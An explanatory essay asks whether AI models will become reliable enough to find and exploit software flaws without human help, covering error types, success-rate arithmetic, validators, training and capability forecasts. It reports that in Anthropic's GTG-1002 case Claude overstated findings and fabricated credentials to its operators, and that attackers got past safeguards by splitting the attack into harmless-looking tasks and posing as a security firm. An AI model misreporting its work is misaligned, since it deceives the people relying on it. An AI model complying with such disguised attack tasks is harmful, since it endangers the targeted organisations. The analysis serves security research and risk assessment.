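# Whether AI models will become reliable enough to exploit software flaws on their own

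## What counts as an error when a model looks for and exploits software flaws

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can search program code for security flaws and sometimes write code that exploits them. Software makers want this ability so they can repair their products, but attackers want it too. Criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers already use general-purpose AI systems in their attacks, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as cited by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

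AI models that look for and exploit software flaws report flaws that do not exist, claim break-ins that never happened and miss flaws that are there. They also succeed on one run and fail on the next, with nothing changed. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, named fabrication as an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. The word "error" covers several problems that have little to do with each other, so whether the obstacle will last depends a good deal on which one is meant.

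### From a flaw to an attack

CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, defines a vulnerability on its page *Vulnerability* as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone break a security policy, written or unwritten. "Flaw" is the shorter word for the same thing.

A hypothetical invoicing website is meant to show each customer only their own invoices, but its programmers forgot to make it check who is asking. The missing check is the flaw. A proof of concept is an input that shows the flaw can be triggered, in this case one request from a test account that returns a stranger's invoice. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to do something the software should forbid, such as copying every invoice in the database. Defenders write exploits too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that an exploit helps prove whether a repair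 worked.

On the invoice site, where the flaw is a missing access check, the proof of concept is already nearly an exploit. With other types of flaw, the gap between the two is much larger. A memory error, where a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, often only crashes the program at first. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test built on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, divides progress toward a full exploit into 16 measurable capabilities on five tiers. On the lowest tier, the model's input reaches the faulty line of code. On the next, it makes the program misbehave. It then gains some control inside a walled-off area of memory, then control outside that area, and on the top tier the attacker's own code runs. Lee and Brumley object that many earlier tests counted a crash as a success.

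Writers don't always separate "proof of concept" from "exploit". CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* combines them in the phrase "proof-of-concept exploit code". In *SoK*, a survey of what models have achieved in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) accept a working exploit as one form of proof that a flaw is real. To interpret a count of flaws that a model "exploited", readers need to know which tier the count refers to.

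It also matters who knew about the flaw. A zero-day is unknown to the software's maker. A one-day is already public but still unpatched on some systems, and an attacker can learn roughly where to look from the published repair. Lee and Brumley's test is a one-day test, because the model receives a short description of the flaw and the repair.

An attack has four stages. The attacker finds a candidate flaw, confirms that it is real, builds an exploit for it, and uses the resulting access to act inside the victim's network. The last stage is by far the longest. The American non-profit MITRE keeps a catalogue of attackers' goals called ATT&CK, and most of its 14 headings cover what attackers do after getting in, such as keeping their access, gaining higher permissions, moving between machines, and carrying data out. Researchers test this stage on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

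### Four errors

Two of the errors are hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In a false finding, the model describes a flaw that the software does not have. In a fabricated result, the model makes a false claim about its own work, such as having obtained a password that turns out not to work. A missed flaw involves no false statement, because the model simply fails to mention the flaw. A changed outcome can be seen only by running the same model on the same task again.

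Suppose the invoice site has ten real flaws, and a model reads its code on Monday. It reports eight flaws, six of which are real. It claims a working exploit for three of those six, but one claim is false because it describes an administrator login that never happened. On Tuesday the same model reads the same code and again reports eight flaws, six of them real, but only four of those six real flaws were on Monday's list.

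Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, which is six out of eight, or 75%, on both days. Recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports, which is six out of ten, or 60%. Neither number shows that the two lists differ or accounts for the imaginary login.

Fixing one kind of error does not necessarily fix the others. If the model left out its two false findings, precision would rise to 100%, but it would still miss four of the ten flaws. If it admitted that the login had failed, precision and recall would stay the same, because the flaw it tried to exploit was real. If Tuesday's run were identical to Monday's, it would repeat all of Monday's mistakes, and the two runs together would find only six flaws instead of eight.

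Any one of these errors can become less common while the others stay the same, but they can still share a cause. For example, a model that misreads code may both invent flaws and miss real ones.

These errors also differ in how easy they are to count. Lbath and colleagues rate systems by precision because people can check every result a system delivers, whereas nobody knows how many flaws it missed in real software. Researchers therefore measure recall in tests where the flaws were planted or already known. Fabricated results are easy to overlook because, as Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers, success at the end of a task does not show whether the system hallucinated along the way. For example, a model that invents three passwords before finding a real one gets the same mark as a model that invents none.

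### Once in twenty, or three times in a row

Suppose that a model succeeds at some task with probability p each time it tries. It fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times running with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is whatever remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts succeed is

pass^k = p^k

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.1, its chance of failing 20 times in a row is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so it succeeds at least once in 20 attempts 88% of the time. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.1^3, or one in 1,000. One could accurately call the model a strong attacker by the first measure or a hopeless one by the second. It would need a p of about 0.96 to succeed three times in a row 88% of the time.

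Which of the two measures applies depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Somebody who attacks a copy of the software on their own computer can keep trying. Inside a victim's network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, and there may be no chance to try again. Retrying also requires a way to recognise the attempt that worked. *τ-bench* (2024), the test of customer-service agents that introduced pass^k, associates pass@k with tasks that have good means of verification, such as programming with automatic tests. If a model claims success on all 20 attempts and only one claim is true, the 88% is of little use to an attacker who cannot tell which one.

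Both formulas require independent attempts with the same p, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) and *Bank-World* (2026) each state. Test scores often break this condition because people use the average over many tasks as p. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran recent models eight times each on financial audit tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 69% of single attempts. With p = 0.69, the formulas predict that at least one success in eight is almost certain and that eight out of eight occurs about 5% of the time. The measured values were 87% and 44%. The model probably solves some tasks nearly always and others nearly never, so further attempts produce fewer first successes and fewer first failures than the formulas predict. These tasks are audits rather than exploits, but the same arithmetic applies to any set of tasks that vary in difficulty.

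Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gave missions to pairs of agents running on the same model. One agent failed 39.4% of the missions and the other failed 37.2%. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together on 14.6%. They failed together on 36.3%, so a second run of the same model is a poor check on the first, whatever the cause. Some of the overlap may come from missions that are hard for any model, since pairs built on models from different vendors also failed together more often than chance would predict.

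Run-to-run consistency is how often the same model gets the same result on the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score it for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate estimated from repeated runs. A model that succeeds half the time scores 0, the lowest possible consistency. A model that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails. At p = 0.1, the score is 0.64 because the model usually fails. High consistency is therefore good only when the success rate is also high. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only the single-attempt success rate, too often from one run, so readers often can't calculate consistency.

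Success also depends on how long the task is. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. A 50% success rate is a low standard for an attacker with only one chance. At that rate, a model succeeds three times in a row one time in eight, compared with about half the time at an 80% rate.

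### The software around the model, and the person beside it

A model on its own takes in text and returns text. To attack anything, it has to work as an agent, which Nie and colleagues describe as a loop: the system observes the current state, picks an action such as running a scanner, carries it out, and reasons over the result before picking the next. The harness is the software that makes this possible by giving the model tools, splitting up the work and checking the results. Anthropic calls it scaffolding and expects it to make attacks far more autonomous because it lets a model chain the stages together. The p in the formulas belongs to the model and the harness jointly, so the same model in a better harness has a different p. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, accordingly define p for one fixed combination of model,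 harness and environment.

A harness may contain a validator, a check outside the model that tests whether a claimed flaw or exploit is real. Lee and Brumley built a strict one that gives no credit for a claim of success alone. To check that a model has triggered a flaw, their grader runs the model's input on the faulty and repaired versions of the program and compares the results. For several of the higher capabilities, it places a fresh random number in memory, and the submitted code has to return that number. However, they count a capability as shown once it has worked a single time, even if the next submission fails, so their scores are closer to pass@k than to pass^k.

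Crashes are easy to validate this way. A missing access check is harder, because a validator cannot detect that a user was wrongly shown a stranger's invoice unless it has a rule about who may see it, and quite possibly nobody wrote that rule down. A validator also tests only what the model submits, so it can reject false findings and fabricated results but cannot find flaws the model missed.

How much a person still has to do is a separate question. Lbath and colleagues offer a scale for it, modelled on the levels of driving automation. Each level describes how the person and the model share the work on one task, such as finding flaws or confirming them.

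| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | Everything |
| A1 | Gives advice | Performs every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Decides on the steps |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Prepares each target, or helps when the system gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Chooses the target |
| A5 | Works across many targets over long periods and recovers from its own failures | Does not choose the targets |

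A system reaches a level only if most of its results are correct. Lbath and colleagues grade correctness on a separate scale. Most results are wrong at C0 and right at C1. At C2, results are correct as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten if no expert rate has been published. C3 applies the same standard as C2 to code that experts and automatic testing tools had already examined for years.

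The scale suits research on flaws better than it suits attacks. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower a system's level, since that is how one learns whether they are correct. A system can therefore be rated A4 even if four in ten of its results are wrong. The scale also ends at the proof that a flaw is real and leaves out what an attacker does next inside a network. For a fully autonomous attack, the system would have to work at A4 or A5 through all four stages and act on each result without a person checking it first. Which of the four kinds of error must become rarer, and by how much, before an attack can succeed without that person?

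## The case that fabrication remains a barrier

One argument is that models can't reliably exploit software flaws on their own unless they very rarely fabricate results. On this view, they will keep claiming flaws and break-ins that don't exist, so attackers will still need someone to check the results. The best-known evidence is an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered on its own service.

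### The campaign Anthropic called GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. It spent the next ten days mapping an attack on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

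The attackers had built a harness around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the harness split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. It then handed these tasks to several copies of Claude. The operators also posed as employees of a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Most of its tools were ordinary open-source ones.

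Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and gave permission before Claude moved from scouting to exploitation, before it used stolen passwords to reach further machines, and before it carried data out. According to Anthropic's blog post of the same title, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Even if all 30 targets had gone through the full sequence, people would have made only 120 to 180 such decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit.

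According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings to its operators and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials (usernames and passwords) that didn't work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. A made-up password is strictly a fabrication, while passing off public information as secret exaggerates something real, though it may hinder an attacker just as much. Anthropic wrote that the attackers had to validate every claimed result carefully, and it called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

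Little data supports that conclusion. Anthropic did not publish how many of Claude's claims were false, how many passwords failed, or whether a fabrication ever caused a break-in to fail. Careful validation of every result is also hard to reconcile with reviews of two to ten minutes, which are too short to recheck four hours of work. Most of the checking was probably automatic. Claude tested which passwords opened which systems, and the harness included a tool for confirming from outside whether an exploit had worked.

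A spy agency might want a person to authorize the choice of a ministry as a target, or the amount of data to steal, even if Claude never made a false statement. The presence of people in the campaign therefore doesn't prove that fabrication kept them there. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months later, describes many kinds of attackers who had adopted the same approach. People still set the targets and reviewed what to take, and at least one attacker's workflow retested the agents' findings before relying on them.

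### Doubts about the claimed autonomy

Many security specialists did not believe Anthropic's account. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let others look for the same attackers in their own networks, and Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt. The pseudonymous offensive-security specialist djnn objected in The Stack that outsiders could verify very little of the report, which did not even name the tools. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* noted that Anthropic had not explained why it linked the group to Beijing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released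 open models, so he also had a stake in the matter.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the attacks, however good or bad that work was. The attackers breached only a handful of the 30 or so targets, so a model can do most of the work and still usually fail. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, treated the figure as a success rate. He doubted Anthropic's account because of his own experience with the models. In remarks repeated in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why they would give these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users couldn't get the same results.

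The academics in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the 90% figure hard to accept, because linking the stages of a complex attack without human validation remains difficult. She cited the hallucinated credentials and described the campaign as advanced automation rather than true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many of the details were plausible but the overall account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely orchestrated them by itself.

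If the sceptics are right that people did more of the work than Anthropic estimates, the barrier looks higher. But their main complaint, that Anthropic's report is unverified, also applies to the fabrications. The invented passwords come from the same report as the estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, so Mitrokotsa uses one unverified claim to cast doubt on another. Fortune (2025) overstated Anthropic's caveat, reporting that the company considered a fully autonomous attack likely still a pipe dream, at least for now. Anthropic had written only that fabrication remained an obstacle.

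### Why a model invents things at all

One campaign can't show whether fabrication will last. The case that it will last needs an explanation of why models fabricate, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers one. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. The paper first shows that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, leads models to produce false statements even if the text contains none.

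Suppose that all plausible statements are either valid or errors, and that there are |V| valid ones and |E| errors. The trained model gives each statement a probability. Anyone can turn this model into a judge of truth with a simple rule: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. Then test the judge on a mixture. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and half are errors picked at random. Let j be the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong, and let g be the share of the model's own output that is false. Kalai and colleagues prove that

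g ≥ 2j − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. It is the gap between the share of real text that the judge accepts and the share of the model's output that it accepts.

To prove this, suppose the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of all possible errors. The model must have given each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects a tenth of the valid text. If the model is perfectly calibrated, so that δ is zero, a tenth of its own output also lies at or below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of the model's output can be valid statements from this group, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one in the group has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the group is false. The judge is therefore wrong about a tenth of the mixture while the model is wrong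 in almost a fifth of its output, so in this precise sense producing a true statement is harder than recognising one.

The other two terms determine how much this matters. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, because if it were large, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its training score, and training would already have made that change.

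The errors are worst for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues don't discuss break-ins, but passwords are similarly arbitrary. The training text doesn't reveal the password to a particular server, so a model that has to supply one will make up a plausible one.

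False findings differ from imaginary passwords because the model has the code and can in principle work out the answer. The paper gives a similar example. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and found one. By this logic, better reasoning should reduce false findings more than it reduces imaginary passwords.

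Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory (2024) fits the search for flaws less well. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version does not define truth separately from the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. By that standard, a correct report of a zero-day would be a hallucination, because nobody has written about the flaw yet. The 2025 paper can avoid this problem by counting only plausible falsehoods as errors.

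Fabrication is still not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Their counterexample is a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of language, so δ is large and the bound no longer implies any errors.

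An agent can also avoid fabrication by running a test. Once it has tried a password and read the server's reply, it can easily tell whether the password works, so j falls to nearly zero and the bound falls with it. But Kalai and colleagues warn that letting a model look things up does not fully solve the problem, because a model whose search finds nothing may still have a reason to guess. The same is true of an agent whose login attempt gets no clear reply.

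### Why a model guesses when it could say "I don't know"

Models have a reason to guess because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 5% sure of an answer can expect 0.05 points from guessing and zero from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair faults in real software. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests are training them to guess instead of admitting ignorance.

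The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering pay only above some chosen confidence t, set t = c/(1 + c) and solve for c:

c = t/(1 − t)

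If a model is told to answer only when it is more than 50% confident, a wrong answer loses 1 point. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and at 90% it is 9. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt this rule and to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions.

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker, with real losses in place of points. If the loss from a failed attempt on a private copy of the software is a twentieth of the gain from a success, the model should try whenever it is more than about 5% confident. If the loss from a failed login inside a guarded network is twenty times the gain from a success, it should try only when it is more than 95% confident. Training on tests with no penalty for wrong answers does little to teach a model to treat these cases differently.

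A validator solves only part of this problem. If it gives a false claim zero points, the model gains nothing by bluffing, but it isn't penalized either. Saying "I don't know" also has a downside for an attacker, because the attack stops even when the model truthfully reports that it found no way in.

### What a confident report is worth

Security testers make a simpler argument, which needs no theorem, that a report of a flaw is not evidence of a flaw, however sure it sounds. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, argues in *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* that a model sees something resembling a flaw it knows from its training and gives the most plausible explanation. To find out whether the flaw exists, somebody has to try to trigger it on the real system.

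In an example from XBOW, its agent suspected a flaw in Z-Push, an open-source server, because the login behaved oddly. A separate program then compared the server's responses to test inputs with its responses to harmless ones. XBOW reported the flaw only after the program found a consistent difference. XBOW writes that without this check, nobody could have known whether the suspicion was a false alarm.

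Experts can fall for a plausible report too. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex flaws in source code with trivial prompting. According to The Stack, the security researcher Sean Heelan looked at the published example and pointed out that Opus appeared to have hallucinated both the bug and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience. Volunteers who maintain free software, including the developers of the data-transfer tool curl, have had to sort through invalid AI-written reports. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* adds that attackers may now face the same trust problem as defenders.

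XBOW also claims that smarter models won't help, because even a perfect reasoner has no direct access to the truth. XBOW sells the checking, so it has a commercial interest in that claim. The claim holds for a model that only reads and writes text, but an agent with tools can observe how the server responds. The Z-Push case is good evidence that something outside the model has to check its claims, but not that a person has to do it, since a program did the checking there. The case for a person is stronger where nobody has written a rule for a program to check, as with the missing access check on the invoice website.

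Hallucination is harder to tolerate in an attack on a guarded network, where errors may compound over many steps, than in penetration testing, where professionals try to break into a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. Happe and Cito (2025), one of whom had 13 years of experience in penetration testing, reviewed two years of work on using language models for it in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*. They think a small amount of hallucination can even be useful there, because human testers also make guesses about a network and try them out. They worry more that the same agent finds different ways in when it attacks the same test network again. Running it repeatedly to make up for this takes time and money, and risks setting off an alarm.

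### An official forecast, and what would refute the view

In May 2025, four months before Anthropic detected GTG-1002, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a forecast consistent with this view. The Centre judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled attackers would need to remain involved. It also expected those attackers to experiment with automating parts of an attack, including finding and exploiting flaws, which is roughly what GTG-1002 later did.

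The NCSC's "unlikely" is a step on a fixed government scale of probabilities, so it leaves room for the forecast to be wrong, and the same document warned that technical surprise was likely. The forecast also covers only "advanced" attacks, not crude ones on poorly defended systems. The assessment never mentions hallucination and gives no reason for expecting people to stay involved. It therefore supports the conclusion that people will remain necessary, but not the explanation that fabrication is the reason.

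Forecasts of this kind can become outdated quickly. The Record noted that in a study Anthropic did with Carnegie Mellon University earlier in 2025, virtually none of the popular models could attack a network of several machines on their own. By November, Anthropic was reporting that Claude had done most of the work in a real campaign.

People who hold this view expect models to keep fabricating results. They should abandon that expectation if fabricated results become rare in long, realistic attack tests, provided the graders count every false claim made during a test instead of checking only the final outcome. Better hallucination scores on factual questions would be weaker evidence, because a model can answer such questions correctly and still misreport its own work.

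They also believe that attacks still need a person because models fabricate. The cleanest test would be to run the same model in the same harness against the same defended networks, with a person checking its claims in only half of the runs. If the unchecked attacks succeeded about as often, fabrication would not be a barrier, even if the model still made things up. A real attack could also settle the question if it ran from break-in to theft against a well-defended target without anyone reviewing the model's claims, and outsiders could examine the logs.

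A rise in the model's share of the work from 90% to 99% would not be enough to show that it can work alone, because a person might still be catching a false password in the remaining 1%. But holders of this view cannot reasonably wait for a model that makes no errors, since human attackers also misread their tools and act on wrong assumptions, yet still break into systems.

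## The case that scale and training will remove the errors

The opposing argument is that fabrication is temporary. A program can usually check whether an exploit works, so developers can train a model on many targets, rewarding it only for working exploits, until failures are rare. If that succeeds, an attacker will no longer need a person to check the results, because few will be wrong.

### How training turns a rare success into a usual one

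A very simple program can judge an attempt. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests models on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions. Each challenge hides a short string of text, the flag, which a contestant normally gets by breaking into the practice system. The grader checks only whether the model's answer contains the correct flag, and gives 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to read what the model did.

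The same 1 or 0 can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries a task many times and the developer adjusts it to make whatever earned a reward more likely. Suppose a model gets a flag on one of 20 attempts, so its average reward is 0.05. The developer subtracts this average from each result, so the success scores +0.95 and each failure scores −0.05. Training then makes the steps of the successful attempt much more likely and the steps of the 19 failures slightly less likely. In the next round the model may succeed twice, which gives the developer two successes to reinforce, and the process repeats.

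In the simplest case, the model chooses between one approach that works and one that fails. If it picks the working approach with probability p, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise in each round by an average of

η p(1 − p)

where η is the size of the training step. With η = 0.1, the model needs about 250 rounds to get from 5% to 50% and another 250 to reach 95%. Getting from 95% to 99% takes about 830 more. Real training methods weigh attempts differently, so these numbers are only an illustration, but there is a simple reason for the slow progress at both ends. A model that nearly always fails rarely produces a success to copy, and a model that nearly always succeeds rarely produces a failure to correct. The last few per cent matter most to an attacker with one chance, and they may be the most expensive to train.

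The method also needs some successful attempts to learn from. If all 20 attempts fail, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. That happens in 36% of rounds when the model's average success rate is 1 in 20, and in 98% of rounds when it is 1 in 1,000. To reduce this problem, developers can begin with easier tasks, or give partial credit for intermediate steps like the tiers in Lee and Brumley's test. They can also begin with a larger model that already succeeds occasionally, and use reinforcement learning to make it succeed regularly.

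Training on exploits that a program checks should also reduce fabricated results. A made-up flag gets no reward, so training favors approaches that work over approaches that end in fabrication. However, an honest "I found no way in" scores no better than a made-up flag, a fault Kalai and colleagues found in most benchmarks. They propose penalizing wrong answers, which is unusually easy in exploit tasks because the program that checks the exploit can also check the model's claim about it.

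Missed flaws are harder to train away, because a developer can penalize a miss only in code with planted or already known flaws.

### Exploit skill without exploit training

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it at first released only to selected partners. The model produced 181 working exploits in a Firefox test, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the new model to write exploits. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

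If Carlini and colleagues are right, models will get better at writing exploits whether or not anyone rewards them for it. That supports the argument from scale more than the argument from exploit training. But the two are hard to separate, because ordinary programming can also be rewarded automatically, by checking whether a program passes its tests. "General improvements" may therefore include a good deal of reinforcement learning on closely related work.

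OpenAI offers approved defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol with further training for security work, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Comparing the two models on the same tasks would show what the further training adds.

Mythos Preview still needed many attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran it about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The result gives little information about how often a single run succeeds.

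### How fast the time horizons have grown

The best-known evidence for steady improvement comes from time horizons. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, tested models from the previous five years on hacking tasks that would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. The 50% horizon, the expert time for tasks that models complete half the time, had doubled about every five months and stood at six minutes. Peters presented this as a rough research note, and his follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), lists single-shot evaluations among its weaknesses.

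In 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, published a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached horizons of about three hours with two million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

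Some of that jump may not come from the larger token budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary, explains that Lyptus reran only the failed tasks with more tokens. If so, the model got a second try at everything it had failed and kept every success, including the lucky ones. If each attempt were a coin toss, the second try would raise the success rate from 50% to 75% even if the extra tokens did nothing.

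Peters and Lyptus found that horizons grew at similar rates, but the horizons they measured were very different in length. Lyptus's horizon of 3.1 hours in February 2026 implies one of about 70 minutes in June 2025, assuming a doubling every 5.7 months. Peters measured six minutes for that month. The gap equals about 20 months of growth, so the choice of tasks and budget matters a great deal.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the stricter 80% horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results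 of METR, a research non-profit that measures horizons on general software tasks.

Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed far above both of AISI's trends. AISI doesn't know whether they began a faster trend or were an isolated jump, partly because its tests had become too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

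### How the doubling time changes the date

If a horizon doubles every d months, the time it takes to grow from H₀ to H is

t = d × log₂(H/H₀)

AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, as an example of a model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would require a 30-fold increase, or about 4.9 doublings, so the projected date depends on the doubling time one picks.

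| Doubling time | Basis | Months needed | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | Lyptus, since 2019 | 48 | October 2029 |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 estimate | 39 | January 2029 |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus, since 2024 | 28 | January 2028 |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 estimate | 23 | August 2027 |

The dates are more than two years apart, and all of them were probably too late. Mythos Preview's perfect score on the six longest tasks suggests that its 80% horizon was already above eight hours in spring 2026, more than a year before the earliest date in the table. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction, but anyone who had used it as one would have underestimated progress. The starting level also matters, because at one doubling every 5.7 months, the difference between Lyptus's 3.1 hours and 10.5 hours moves any such date by ten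 months.

### Forecasts that have come due

AISI also underestimated how models would do on its hardest test. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

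A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI's forecast therefore failed on an easier test than intended. The error can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same extra access. AISI now sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

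Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports. No defenders were watching the simulated network, so Zero Energy doesn't refute the Centre's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

Security firms were still cautious in July 2026. In Business Standard's *AI-powered cyberattacks are rising*, Suchit Karnik of RAH Infotech said that reliable end-to-end autonomy was still some distance away because agents were not consistently dependable in complex environments. Rafe Pilling of Sophos was less concerned about AI replacing hackers than about one person with AI doing the work of a team. The Astra results five months later weaken Karnik's claim about complex environments, at least undefended ones, but do not affect Pilling's point about productivity.

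OpenAI's safety classifications moved quickly too. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) announced the company's first launch of a model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. By August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the next level. A model is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The definition sets no success rate, so a model could qualify by succeeding once in many attempts on each system.

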